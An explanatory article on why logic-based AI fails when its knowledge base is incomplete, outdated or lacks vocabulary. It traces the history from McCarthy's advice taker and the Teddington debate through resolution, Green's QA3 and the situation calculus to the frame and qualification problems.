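# The limits of logic-based AI when knowledge is incomplete or the world changes

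## What deduction guarantees and what it needs from its premises

In logic-based AI, a program stores what it knows as sentences in a formal language and acts on what it can deduce from them. It is a branch of symbolic AI, which includes all methods that work on explicit, human-readable symbols and rules, whether or not they use formal logic. The most influential advocate of logic-based AI was the computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), McCarthy wanted to formalize commonsense reasoning, the kind people use for everyday problems such as getting to the airport.

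Deduction is attractive for AI because it guarantees a true conclusion whenever its premises (the sentences it takes as given) are true. It does not guarantee that the premises are true, and a machine that acts in the world rarely has premises that are both complete and up to date. A mathematical proof has to cover every contingency, but a traveler planning a trip to the airport sensibly ignores earthquakes and meteor strikes and accepts the risk that one will occur.

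### Facts, rules and what follows from them

Predicate logic, also known as first-order logic, is the standard formal language for this work. Its simplest sentences apply a predicate, which stands for a property or relation, to the names of particular things. Its general sentences use variables together with "for all" (∀) or "there exists" (∃). In *Predicate Calculus*, a section of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023), David Poole and Alan Mackworth give an example with two facts and a rule:

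- `in(kim, r123)`: Kim is in room 123.
- `part_of(r123, cs_building)`: room 123 is part of the computer science building.
- `∀X ∀Y ∀Z in(X, Y) ← part_of(Z, Y) ∧ in(X, Z)`: whatever is in a part of a place is in that place. (The arrow reads "if" and ∧ reads "and".)

A collection of facts and rules like this one is called a knowledge base. If X is Kim, Y is the building and Z is room 123, each condition of the rule matches a stored fact. So `in(kim, cs_building)` follows, although nobody wrote it down.

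An interpretation consists of a set of things, a choice of which thing each name refers to, and a choice of which things each predicate is true of. A model of a knowledge base is an interpretation that makes every sentence in it true. A sentence $g$ follows from the knowledge base, or is a logical consequence of it, if $g$ is true in every model. This is written $KB \models g$. In Poole and Mackworth's example, room 023 is also part of the building, but the three sentences do not mention it. They have a model in which room 023 is somewhere else, so "room 023 is part of the building" is true but is not a logical consequence of them.

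A program cannot usually check every model, since there may be infinitely many. It applies mechanical rules to the sentences instead, and $KB \vdash g$ means that such a proof procedure can derive $g$. *Propositional Definite Clauses*, from the same textbook, defines the two properties that matter:

- A procedure is sound if it derives only logical consequences: if $KB \vdash g$, then $KB \models g$.
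- A procedure is complete if it can derive all of them: if $KB \models g$, then $KB \vdash g$.

*Knowledge-Based Agents*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, points out that predicate logic has procedures that are both sound and complete. However, when a sentence does not follow from the knowledge base, the search for a proof may never end. A complete procedure finds everything that follows from the knowledge base, but the knowledge base itself may be incomplete, with only three sentences about a building with four hundred rooms.

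A logic is monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) proves that ordinary predicate logic has this property. It holds because each new premise can only rule out models, so whatever was true in all of the old models is still true in all of those that remain. Monotonicity is desirable in mathematics, since a theorem should survive the discovery of further theorems. But it means that a default, a rule that holds unless there is information to the contrary, has no direct place in such a logic.

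### Deduction preserves truth but does not supply it

*Individuals and Relations*, a chapter in an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, explains why we can expect a string of symbols that a computer derives to be true of something real, such as a building. The designer picks a world to describe, decides what each symbol refers to in it, and writes a knowledge base of sentences that are true there. That world, with those meanings, is then a model of the knowledge base. A logical consequence of the knowledge base is true in all its models, so it is true in that world.

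The argument fails if any of the designer's sentences is false, because then the actual world is not among the models and the proof does not apply to it. Lecture slides from the University of Washington state that if the knowledge base is true in the real world, then so is anything that a sound procedure derives from it. The procedure cannot check whether the knowledge base is true, because it only takes in and puts out symbols, and their meanings are in the heads of the people who use it. The UMBC slides make this point under the heading "No independent access to the world".

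### Four ways a knowledge base can fall short

Suppose that a robot delivers parcels in Kim's building, and that its designer extends the three sentences above with four more:

- `leads_to(corridor_b, r123)`: corridor B leads to room 123.
- `clear(corridor_b)`: corridor B is clear.
- `reachable(R) ← leads_to(C, R) ∧ clear(C)`: the robot can reach a room if a clear corridor leads to it.
- `deliver(P, R) ← in(P, R) ∧ reachable(R)`: a parcel for a person goes to the room that the person is in, if the robot can reach it.

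The prover, the program that runs the proof procedure, derives `reachable(r123)` and then `deliver(kim, r123)`, and the robot sets off. This works as long as the seven sentences are true and contain enough information for the job.

Suppose nobody has recorded that corridor B is clear. The corridor is clear in some models of the remaining sentences and not in others, so the knowledge base settles neither `reachable(r123)` nor its negation, which is what incomplete knowledge means in the strict sense. The prover returns nothing and the parcel stays on the shelf, but the program has drawn no false conclusion. Poole and Mackworth work through a similar case in *Knowledge-Level Debugging*, where a program cannot prove that a lamp is lit because nobody has told it that a certain switch is down. Many programs do treat whatever they cannot prove as false. This closed-world assumption is an extra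 premise about the knowledge base, not part of deduction. Under it, the robot's program would conclude that the corridor is not clear because nobody recorded that it is.

A wrong fact does more damage. Say the designer types room 132 for room 123 in the sentence about Kim, and a clear corridor leads to room 132 as well. The prover derives `deliver(kim, r132)`. The proof has the same steps as a correct one, and nothing about it looks doubtful. In *Knowledge-Level Debugging*, an expert describing the wiring of a house names the wrong switch in one rule, and the program proves that a dark lamp is lit. A sound procedure can reach a false answer only by using a false sentence, so a person can find the culprit by walking back through the proof. The lamp is lit because its socket is live, the socket is live because one wire is live, that wire is live because another is. At each step the person reports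 whether the conditions are really true, until a rule turns up whose conditions are all true and whose conclusion is false. It is a neat method, but it can start only when somebody has noticed that the lamp is dark, and every judgment of truth along the way comes from the person. (It also deals with one false sentence at a time, whereas in a long proof the errors of many slightly unreliable premises accumulate.)

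Premises can also become false over time. If Kim moves to room 210, `in(kim, r123)` is no longer true, although it was when the designer wrote it. Rules can become false too. If the building's managers install doors that lock at six, "a clear corridor makes a room reachable" no longer holds in the evenings. Until someone records the change, the prover uses the outdated premise just as it would use one that was wrong from the start, and the robot takes Kim's parcel to Kim's old office.

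Even if someone records the change by adding `in(kim, r210)`, the old conclusion still stands, because the logic is monotonic. The robot's rules so far all have conditions on one side and a single positive conclusion on the other. According to *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, also from Poole and Mackworth's book, the negation of a basic fact can never follow from rules of this type. The knowledge base therefore places Kim in two rooms, and if the robot can reach both, the prover derives two deliveries for one parcel.

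A careful designer might exclude this by adding a sentence saying that nobody is in two different rooms at once. That makes things worse, because the knowledge base now implies both that Kim is in room 123 and that Kim is not in room 123, and every sentence follows from a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on classical logic gives a short proof. Take any sentence, such as "the stairwell is safe for wheels", and assume that it is false. The premises still yield a sentence and its negation. The rules of the logic allow one to reject any assumption under which that happens, so it is not the case that the stairwell is unsafe, and therefore it is safe. The same steps also prove that the stairwell is unsafe. A logic in which a contradiction implies everything is called explosive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) notes that most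 of the standard alternatives to classical logic are explosive too. Whether a particular program finds such a proof depends on how it searches, but soundness doesn't prevent it, since each of these proofs is a valid deduction.

The remaining shortfall is in the vocabulary. Suppose the building buys cleaning machines that roam the corridors and leave the floor wet. The knowledge base has a word for "clear" but none for a cleaning machine or a wet floor, so nobody can state the new facts or ask about them. The software that turns camera images into sentences can use only the existing words. If it reports the corridor as clear, the prover derives a route and the robot skids. If it reports nothing, the prover finds no route, and the delivery is held up even though the machine will be gone in a minute. From outside, the vocabulary gap looks like a false or missing fact, but adding or correcting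 a sentence will not fix it. Someone has to add the new word and then review every rule that should mention it.

No choice of vocabulary avoids this because, according to *Predicate Calculus*, the world does not determine what the individuals are. Designers choose the vocabulary, and their choice determines in advance what the system can represent. One designer might treat pink as a property of objects, and another might treat it as an individual, a color that objects have. A third might not distinguish pink from red, and a fourth might find pink too coarse and use coral and salmon instead.

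### Distribution shift, and its counterpart in a knowledge base

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was built or trained for and those in which it is used. A learned model estimates from examples how an output $Y$ (such as a label) depends on an input $X$ (such as an image). *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026), a statistics paper on combining data from different populations, defines the shift in its broadest form, as a difference in the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$.

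The joint distribution can change in more than one way. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, but the relation between inputs and outputs, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and must work at night. Under concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) illustrates this with a traffic-light controller that counts the cars in each lane. The same counts as in training may lead to quite different traffic over the next few minutes. Hodge and colleagues also discuss the arrival of a class that was absent from the training data, which they treat as a form of label shift, a change in the distribution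 of labels.

These definitions are hard to apply when the new inputs do not overlap with the old ones, because there is no shared input at which to compare outputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) matches the two sets of inputs through optimal transport, a method for pairing up two distributions with the least total mismatch. It bases its measure of concept shift on the matched pairs, so the measure is well defined even when the inputs do not overlap.

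These ideas apply to a knowledge base only by analogy, because it contains no probability distribution, but the analogy is fairly close. Concept shift corresponds to outdated premises. The question "where does Kim's parcel go?" is the same as last week, but the right answer has changed. A new class corresponds to the vocabulary gap. Hodge and colleagues mention a traffic-sign detector built for Europe that is shown a Chinese sign. A detector with a fixed list of labels has much the same problem as camera software that has only the word "clear". A fact that was wrong from the start involves no shift and corresponds to a mislabeled training example.

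Logic has an advantage under covariate shift. When the robot moves to the upper floors, every true sentence about the ground floor remains true. The robot lacks facts about the new corridors, so the prover returns nothing, whereas a learned model would typically still produce an output. A rule also holds in corridors the robot has never visited, provided that it is true of all corridors. "A clear corridor makes a room reachable" is false of a corridor with steps in it. If the ground floor has no steps, this error can go unnoticed for years without causing a failed delivery there, and then cause one every day upstairs.

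### Axioms carry no record of when they were true

Safety engineers who work with learned systems write down the conditions under which their claims hold. Hodge and colleagues describe the operational design domain, which specifies the system and the environment in which engineers have argued it can operate safely. Outside that domain, engineers can't assume that the guarantees hold, and detecting that the system has left the domain is hard enough to need separate monitoring.

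A knowledge base has such a domain too, but the axioms do not state it. The sentence `clear(corridor_b)` includes no date, floor plan or robot width. McCarthy addresses this problem in *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993), where he writes $ist(c, p)$ for "the proposition $p$ is true in the context $c$". An ordinary axiom contains only $p$. In the method Poole and Mackworth describe for building a knowledge base, the designer chooses the world, then the names and then the relations, and tells the computer nothing until it is time to write the axioms. The earlier decisions stay in the designer's head, or at best in documentation that the proof procedure never uses.

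So the prover returns the same proof a year after the designer finishes as it did on the first day, whether or not Kim still works in room 123. The only sign of trouble that can arise within the axioms is a contradiction, and that requires someone to add the new fact and another axiom to make it incompatible with the old one. Even then, the contradiction shows only that at least one premise is false, not which one. A learned model's parameters don't show when the model no longer applies either, but engineers who have kept the training data can measure how far a new input lies from it. A list of axioms contains no past cases to use for such a measurement.

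## Programs that act on what they can prove, 1958 to 1969

In November 1958, at a symposium at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, England, McCarthy proposed a program that would decide what to do by deduction. He called it the advice taker. His paper, *Programs with Common Sense*, appeared the next year in the proceedings, the National Physical Laboratory's *Mechanisation of Thought Processes* (1959). (One archived copy of the paper dates the meeting to December 1959, which is a mistake.)

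Programs that worked with logic already existed. The Logic Theorist, by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, searched for proofs of theorems in propositional logic, and Herbert Gelernter had a similar program for geometry. The subject matter of both programs was a formal system, but their heuristics, the rules of thumb for choosing the next step, were in the code. McCarthy wanted to write the heuristics as sentences in the formal language too, so that anyone could improve a program's behavior by telling it something, while knowing little or nothing about its inner workings.

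### Telling a program instead of reprogramming it

McCarthy said that a program has common sense if it automatically deduces "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it is told and what it already knows. This definition concerns only inference, so what people tell the program doesn't have to be true. It also leaves open how wide the class of consequences must be.

McCarthy's long-term aim was a program that learns from experience as well as people do. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already adjust the weights it gave to features of a position and avoid positions from which it had lost before. But no existing or proposed scheme could discover an abstract principle of play, such as what checkers players call the opposition. McCarthy thought that a machine could discover such a principle only if it could represent the principle fairly simply, and that machine code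 and nerve nets were bad at this. A small, interesting change in behavior does not correspond to a small change in the code. He compared this to mutating a set of blueprints, which would usually produce parts that don't fit together. He therefore wanted programs that could be told facts before he tried to build ones that learn, because a program that cannot take in a fact from a person has no way to represent that fact if it discovers it alone.

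Programmers instruct machines mainly in imperatives, whereas people instruct each other mainly by describing the situation and adding a few imperatives about what they want. McCarthy granted that imperatives run faster and presuppose no earlier knowledge. In favor of declarative sentences, he argued that:

- they can draw on what the program already has in memory;
- they have logical consequences, which the speaker need not spell out;
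- their order matters less, so it is easier to have afterthoughts;
- the speaker needs to know less about the current state of the program.

The point about afterthoughts applies to additions but not to corrections. If someone tells the delivery robot Kim's new room number, the old conclusion stays in place.

### The route to the airport

McCarthy's example has someone sitting at a desk at home, with a car also at home, who wants to get to the airport. Sixteen premises go into the deduction. They fall into five groups (commas mean "and"):

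- **Where things are.** `at(I, desk)`, `at(desk, home)`, `at(car, home)`, `at(home, county)` and `at(airport, county)`, with a rule that `at` is transitive: if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z.
- **What is feasible.** Within a walkable area, I can walk from where I am to anywhere else in it. The conclusion of this rule is written `can(go(y, z, walking))`. The rule for driving is similar, but it also requires that the car is at the starting point and that I am at the car. Home is walkable and the county is drivable.
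- **What going does.** `did(go(x, y, z)) → at(I, y)`: after going from x to y, I am at y.
- **The goal.** `want(at(I, airport))`.
- **General rules about achieving things.** The predicate `canachult(x, y, z)` means that in a situation where x holds, one can do y, and y ultimately brings about z. It follows if x makes y possible and doing y results in z. Another rule joins two such steps into a program, written `prog(y, u)`, for doing y and then u.

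The last of the general rules turns a proof into an action:

`x, canachult(x, prog(y, z), w), want(w) → do(y)`

In words, if x holds now, and y followed by z leads from x to something wanted, do y. The deduction then runs as follows:

1. If I am at the desk, I can walk to the car.
2. If I am at the car, I can drive from home to the airport.
3. If I have walked to the car, I am at the car.
4. If I have driven to the airport, I am at the airport.
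5. So from the desk, walking to the car gets me to the car.
6. And from the car, driving gets me to the airport.
7. So from the desk, walking and then driving gets me to the airport.
8. `do(go(desk, car, walking))`.

When the program deduces a sentence of the form `do(...)`, it obeys it. There is no separate component that makes decisions.

The premises leave out time. Once the person has walked to the car, `at(I, car)` is true and `at(I, desk)` is false, but nothing in the deduction removes the false sentence. McCarthy expected a routine that answers "where am I" to supply `at(I, desk)`, but he did not describe how the program would discard an outdated answer. If `at(I, desk)` stays in memory, the same eight steps produce a second command to walk to the car.

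The deduction routine was meant to be simple. Its first version would list every one-step consequence of a set of premises, and McCarthy warned against applying it to everything in memory because that would take too long. He said any intelligence the program had would be in the procedures that chose the premises. Facts would be filed in lists under the things they concerned. To get to the airport, the program would look first under the exact goal, `want(at(I, airport))`, then under the more general `want(at(I, x))` for rules about walking and driving, and then under `want(x)` for general rules about achieving things. McCarthy sketched part of this search and left the rest for another paper.

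### The argument in Teddington

In the discussion after the talk, which is printed in the proceedings, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation, said that the paper belonged in a Journal of Half-Baked Ideas. He argued that `at` could not be transitive if it covered both a person at a desk and a desk at home, because it would then mean something like "in the immediate neighborhood of", and everything would be near everything else. He also complained that the example ignored time, when the right action surely depended on when the flight left, how far away the airport was and how fast the car went. He added that a taxi might be cheaper, or that one might cancel the flight. His main objection was that even if a machine somehow had millions of facts in memory, it would still have to pick out the few that should serve as premises, and he did not believe that any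 program could separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones for an arbitrary problem.

Oliver Selfridge, who presented his learning system Pandemonium at the same symposium, thought that Bar-Hillel took deduction too seriously. "I have never yet heard of someone drawing correct conclusions from correct premises," he said. He judged the program by whether McCarthy could change it until it did what McCarthy wanted, regardless of logical consistency. Bar-Hillel answered that this defense was beside the point if the advice taker was supposed to reason by faultless deduction. Selfridge replied that he was defending McCarthy, not the program.

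McCarthy replied to both of them that "the logic is intended to be faultless although its premises cannot be guaranteed." He added that the conclusion was the command to walk to the car. The logic was not meant to prove `at(I, airport)`, the statement that the traveler is at the airport.

The complaint about `at` matters little, because none of the eight steps uses the premise that `at` is transitive. McCarthy said that he meant the relation between a place and a part of that place, which is transitive. That meaning fits a desk at home better than it fits a person at a desk.

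The reply is weaker on time and taxis. The program never proves that it will be at the airport, but it does prove step 7, that walking and then driving leads there, and the command depends on that step. If the car won't start or the flight has left, step 7 is false or useless, but the program still issues the command. Bar-Hillel also said that "walk to your car" could not follow from the premises in any serious sense. Formally it does follow, because the rule that leads from a plan to `do` is one of the premises. His objection was really to that rule, which makes the program begin any plan that works. If premises about taxis are added, the program can deduce two commands, to walk to the car and to phone for a taxi, but it cannot compare them.

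McCarthy did not answer the objection about relevance, since he did not explain how a program finds the right premises. He explained only that, by saying the premises could be expected to be in memory, he had meant to rule out cheating, such as giving the machine a separate sentence for each pair of places one can drive between. With $n$ places in the county there would be $n(n-1)/2$ such sentences, or 499,500 for a thousand places. People clearly don't remember all of those, which shows why deduction is useful.

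Bar-Hillel also thought a sound version of the argument would have to be many orders of magnitude more complex. McCarthy agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he thought the small one already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that adding the complexity would be easy once someone had solved them.

Work began on implementing the advice taker. McCarthy and Minsky wrote in an MIT progress report that they were developing the programming language LISP both to program it and for more general use. According to a survey excerpted by HOPL, an online archive on the history of programming languages, Fischer Black created a system that could solve all of McCarthy's advice-taker problems.

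### The reasoning program

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) expanded the design, partly in answer to Bar-Hillel's remark that McCarthy's 1958 paper rested on unstated philosophical assumptions. They divided intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part is a representation of the world from which the solutions to problems follow. The heuristic part is the mechanism that finds those solutions and decides what to do. They said that most AI research until then had gone into the heuristic part, and they devoted their paper entirely to the epistemological part.

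McCarthy and Hayes's "reasoning program", or RP, can store pictures, scenes and sounds in whatever form is convenient, but it relies mainly on sentences in a formal language. These describe all the other data, the subroutines, the goals and the program's assessment of its own progress. RP's information is adequate for a problem if it logically implies that some strategy will solve the problem. RP looks for a strategy that it can prove will work and executes it if it finds one. McCarthy and Hayes also described a simpler version called the Missouri program, which does no searching and has the motto "Show me". A person presents a proof step by step, and the program checks each step and acts once the proof has established that it should.

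The split clarifies what it means to say that a program can do something. McCarthy and Hayes gave three possible meanings. The first is that some subroutine would achieve the goal if it were in memory, whether or not the program has any information about it. The second is that such a subroutine exists and the program's information implies that it will work, by a proof the program could check. The third is that the program's ordinary problem-solving procedure will find the subroutine. A program can meet the second condition but not the third, because it can have all the information it needs and still never find the proof.

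A strategy can also be provably correct but impossible to carry out. McCarthy and Hayes gave the example of a safe with a combination lock. The axioms easily imply that dialing the combination opens the safe, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't know the combination. They added a term for the person's idea of the combination, which the person can dial if they have one. To prove that dialing it opens the safe, the program needs a further premise that the person's idea of the combination is the actual combination. So the designer has to describe what the person knows as well as what is true of the safe.

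Their small examples bear out half of McCarthy's reply about scale. The conceptual difficulties did appear in miniature, as he had predicted, but they were not easy to solve. A plan to look up a telephone number and dial it needs only a few premises, but the proof failed until they added that people still have their telephone after looking up a number. The need to state such facts about what an action leaves unchanged is the frame problem. Listing what might go wrong with the call raised another difficulty, later known as the qualification problem.

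McCarthy and Hayes mentioned that one could pursue AI without the philosophy by simulating natural selection on computer programs in a demanding environment. They said this approach had had little success but might work. In one sentence, without further argument, they wrote that they thought it dangerous because the designer might not understand how the resulting program's intelligence worked, and such a program "might get out of control". Their technical objection, which McCarthy had made in 1958, was that learning a new fact does not correspond to a small change in machine code. The reasoning program is easier to understand and modify because its information consists of sentences that a person can read and change one at a time, though reading them does not reveal everything that follows from them.

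According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McCarthy thought a logical account would help people understand a reasoning problem even if the eventual program did not use a theorem prover. But a program like RP does need one, and by 1969 there was a good one.

### Resolution

In traditional logic, each step of a proof is small enough for a person to see at once that it is correct, but a computer doesn't need such small steps. Robinson's *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965) replaced the usual collection of small rules with a single larger one, which is sound and, by itself, complete for predicate logic.

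Resolution works on clauses. A clause is a list of basic statements or negations of basic statements, joined by "or" (∨). If one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, the rule cancels the pair and joins what is left (¬ means "not"):

$$\frac{A \lor B \qquad \lnot A \lor C}{B \lor C}$$

This is sound because $A$ is either true or false. If it is false, $B$ must be true, and if it is true, $C$ must be.

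To prove a statement, the prover adds its negation to the premises and looks for a contradiction, which appears as an empty clause. For example, to prove that the delivery robot can reach room 123, the prover adds `¬reachable(r123)`. The rule about reachable rooms becomes `¬leads_to(C, R) ∨ ¬clear(C) ∨ reachable(R)`. Setting R to room 123 lets the negated goal cancel the last part of the rule, which leaves `¬leads_to(C, r123) ∨ ¬clear(C)`. The fact that corridor B leads to room 123 cancels the first part of this clause and sets C to corridor B. The fact that corridor B is clear cancels the rest. The clause is now empty, so the robot can reach room 123.

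The prover filled in R and C only when a match required it. Earlier procedures first replaced variables with names, in every combination up to some level, and then tested the resulting sentences for a contradiction. Robinson pointed out that even for some quite simple problems, the number of combinations becomes too large for a computer to handle before a contradiction appears. Resolution avoids this growth, but it does not specify which of the many possible pairs of clauses to try. Robinson called the most direct procedure based on it "quite inefficient" and ended his paper with some principles for narrowing the search.

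### How QA3 turned proofs into plans

Cordell Green, at the Stanford Research Institute, used resolution to build QA3, a working program in the spirit of the advice taker. Users typed in facts as axioms and questions as theorems for it to prove. Green explained in *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems* that a yes-or-no answer isn't enough for planning. Someone who asks whether any sequence of moves takes a robot to position c also wants to know the moves.

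His solution was to attach an extra term, ANSWER, to the negated question. The term takes no part in the cancelling, but whenever the prover fills in a variable elsewhere in the clause, it fills it in there too. In one example a robot starts at a, can move from a to b or d, from d to b, and from b to c. Each axiom about position has an additional argument for the state of the world, so that `AT(a, s0)` means that the robot is at a in the initial state, and `move(a, b, s)` is the state that results from moving from a to b in state s. (A robot can therefore be at a in one state and at b in the next without contradiction, which the airport premises did not allow for.) The proof goes backward from the goal:

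1. The negated question is `¬AT(c, s) ∨ ANSWER(s)`.
2. The axiom about moving from b to c gives `¬AT(b, s) ∨ ANSWER(move(b, c, s))`.
3. The axiom about moving from a to b gives `¬AT(a, s) ∨ ANSWER(move(b, c, move(a, b, s)))`.
4. The fact that the robot starts at a leaves only `ANSWER(move(b, c, move(a, b, s0)))`.

Read from the inside out, this is the plan to move from a to b and then from b to c. Green proved that answers built in this way always follow from the axioms. The detour through d would have been just as acceptable, because the question is only whether a suitable state exists. Like McCarthy's rule for `do`, it doesn't require the plan to be the best one.

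If QA3 ran out of time or space, it reported that it had found no proof. If it finished searching for both a proof and a disproof and found neither, it reported insufficient information. Because the procedure is complete, this second report meant that the axioms did not settle the question. Incomplete knowledge could also produce a correct answer that was useless as a plan. In another of Green's examples, one player is at a or at b, and the question is whether a second player can meet the first. QA3 proved that the second player can do so by moving to a or by moving to b, but could not prove which move would work.

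A second paper, *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969), added axioms for tests, so that a plan could include a step such as "if you are at b, do this, and otherwise do that". Green also gave an axiom for asking directions. If the robot has no route beyond b but a guide lives there, QA3 can prove that going to b, asking, and following the advice will work. The robot can therefore plan without knowing the whole route, but only because someone included the guide in the axioms.

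QA3 did well on the test problems of the day. Green spent two hours at a teletype entering all the facts from SIR, an earlier question-answering program that needed a new subroutine for each new relation. QA3 then answered essentially all of SIR's questions, except those that relied on its "exception principle", by which specific facts override general ones and which a monotonic logic cannot accommodate. It also answered all 23 questions in another published set, including 16 that a rival program called DEDUCOM had failed to answer. Answers took from a few seconds to a few minutes. Most of these problems came from other researchers' papers, and Green cautioned that they did not necessarily indicate how QA3 would perform on practical problems.

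QA3 also partly answered Bar-Hillel's question about relevance. It kept all its axioms in one store and began each proof with only the negated question on a separate working list. It then added axioms that could cancel something already on the list. QA3 thus treated an axiom as relevant if it matched. Matches were easy to check, but a matching axiom did not necessarily lead to a proof. Each useless axiom could generate many useless clauses, and in practice the program had room for only a few hundred clauses.

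With so little room, QA3's success depended heavily on how people wrote the axioms. Several people tried to write axioms for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Many of their sets of axioms produced no solution. With a good set of 13 axioms, QA3 solved the three-disc puzzle easily, generating 98 clauses and keeping 25. Green expected four discs to be much harder.

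### When the robot's axioms mispredict

The institute also had a robot cart with a television camera, a range-finder and bumpers. It could move objects only by pushing them. Green wrote an axiom that if an object is movable and there is a suitable path, pushing the object along the path puts it at the far end. He knew that the axiom was inaccurate, because the floor was uneven, objects slipped against the bumper, and the robot had no information about how their weight was distributed. At best, a box would end up near the predicted place.

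Green's remedy was to have the robot use its sensors after each action to test whether what the proof implied was true, within some margin of error. If the test failed, QA3 would look for a new plan starting from the actual position. If the robot had bumped into an obstacle missing from its model of the world, it would add the obstacle before QA3 looked for a new plan. For pushing, he expected the robot to repeat this process several times, getting closer to the target each time, but he could say only that "hopefully, the process converges".

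Green had not expressed the loop in logic, so the part of the system that noticed a false premise and replaced it was outside the deduction. The same was true of McCarthy's "where am I" routine, which was a separate program. Green saw an advantage in this arrangement, because a robot that checks its results can use simpler, less accurate axioms, which can give shorter proofs.

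## Describing a world that changes, 1969 to 1991

Green's robot checked its surroundings after each push, but to make a plan it had to predict what each push would do. Each prediction was a deduction about a state of the world that did not exist yet. In the 1969 paper that described the reasoning program, McCarthy and Hayes set out a general notation for these deductions, the situation calculus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most later work on the logic of action and change grew out of it. Researchers using logic had to write down every premise about change, and they found that they needed far more premises than they had expected.

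### Situations, fluents and results

A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody could describe one in full, so a program has only some facts about a situation and deduces others from them. A fluent is a property whose truth can change from one situation to the next. It takes the situation as an extra argument, as position does in Green's axioms, so `clear(corridor_b, s)` means corridor B is clear in situation s.

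McCarthy and Hayes wrote `result(p, a, s)` for the situation that results when person p does action a in situation s. They used it to state a law about opening a safe with a key. If, in situation s, person p is at safe sf and has a key k that fits it, then the safe is open in `result(p, opens(sf, k), s)`. The law treats whether a key fits a safe as permanent, so that condition does not depend on s.

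Situations can be hypothetical. If someone offers Mr. Smith $250 for his car, he can work out enough about what would happen if he accepted to decide not to sell, even though his mood in that situation is undetermined. McCarthy and Hayes admitted that `result` is an approximation, because an action that nobody is going to take does not lead to one definite situation. For example, a man asked how he would feel after challenging someone to a duel may reply that it depends on what made him do it.

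### Planning to find something out

A person's knowledge can change too, so it can be a fluent. In McCarthy and Hayes's example of a combination safe, a person's plan to dial their idea of the combination works if that idea matches the actual combination in the situation in which they dial.

An earlier action can make them equal. Suppose that the combination is in a notebook in the desk. The designer adds an axiom that after reading the notebook, a person's idea of the combination is the combination. The program can then prove that reading and dialing will open the safe, though it doesn't have the number when it makes the plan. (As with Green's guide who gives directions, somebody has to tell the program that the notebook exists.)

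The notation needs a separate function for each type of fact, such as `idea-of-combination` and `idea-of-phone-number`, because a neater, general function for a person's idea of anything leads to a false conclusion. The logic allows one to replace any expression with an equal one, so if John's number is 321-7580, one can replace "321-7580" with "John's number". Everyone who understands the numeral has a correct idea of 321-7580, so by substitution they would all have a correct idea of John's number.

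### The telephone call

McCarthy and Hayes worked through a plan of this kind in which p looks up q's number in the telephone book and then dials it. They wrote seven premises, which amount to the following:

- In the initial situation, p has a telephone book that lists q.
- If someone has the book and it lists q, then after looking q up, that person's idea of q's number is q's number.
- If q is at home and p has a telephone, then p and q are in conversation after p dials q's number.
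- In the initial situation, q is at home and p has a telephone.

In s1, the situation after the look-up, p knows the number. To apply the premise about dialing in s1, the prover must establish that q is at home and p has a telephone in s1. The premises state these facts only for the initial situation, s0. They have models in which p's telephone disappears when p looks up the number, so the conclusion does not follow.

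McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by extending the premise about looking up numbers. The new premise adds that q stays in the same place during the look-up and that p keeps whatever p had. They called these additions "quite ad hoc". The new premise isn't always true, since q may go out while p is looking up the number.

The frame problem is the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unaffected property. A frame axiom states that a particular action does not change a particular fluent, which is a property that can vary over time. For example, a frame axiom might state that switching on a light does not change a box's location. With $n$ actions and $m$ fluents, a designer may have to write as many as $mn$ frame axioms. A robot with 100 actions and 50 fluents has 5,000 pairs of actions and fluents. If each action changes two fluents, the designer still has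 to write frame axioms for the other 4,800 pairs. Adding one fluent, for wet floors, may require another hundred.

Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, adds that frame axioms depend on context. In a world of toy blocks, lifting block B off block A normally leaves block C clear, but not if the same movement also puts block D on top of C.

A patient designer can write all the frame axioms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this technique has worked for quite complex problems. The difficulty is expressing the same information concisely. English can do it in five words, "everything else stays the same", but predicate logic had no obvious equivalent.

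McCarthy and Hayes suggested borrowing a convention from programming languages, in which an assignment statement changes one variable and leaves the others alone. Fluents, the conditions that can change over time, would belong to a "frame". A designer would describe an action by the fluents it changes, and the program would treat the rest as unchanged. They did not develop the idea. Raphael (1970), at the Stanford Research Institute, had no solution to present either, so in *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems* he described the approaches researchers were pursuing and invited readers to suggest better ones.

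### Conditions that nobody can finish listing

Even after the repair, the premises imply that dialing the right number always leads to a conversation. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven things that could go wrong:

- Someone has torn out the page with q's number.
- p is blind.
- Someone has deliberately inked out the number.
- The telephone company printed the wrong number.
- q got the telephone only recently.
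- The telephone system is out of order.
- q is suddenly incapacitated.

A designer can add a condition to exclude each of these, but can always think of more. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions for an action to succeed. The frame problem is different because the list of frame axioms is finite once the designer has fixed the actions and fluents, with at most 5,000 in the example above. The conditions for a telephone call have no such limit, and many involve things the knowledge base has no word for.

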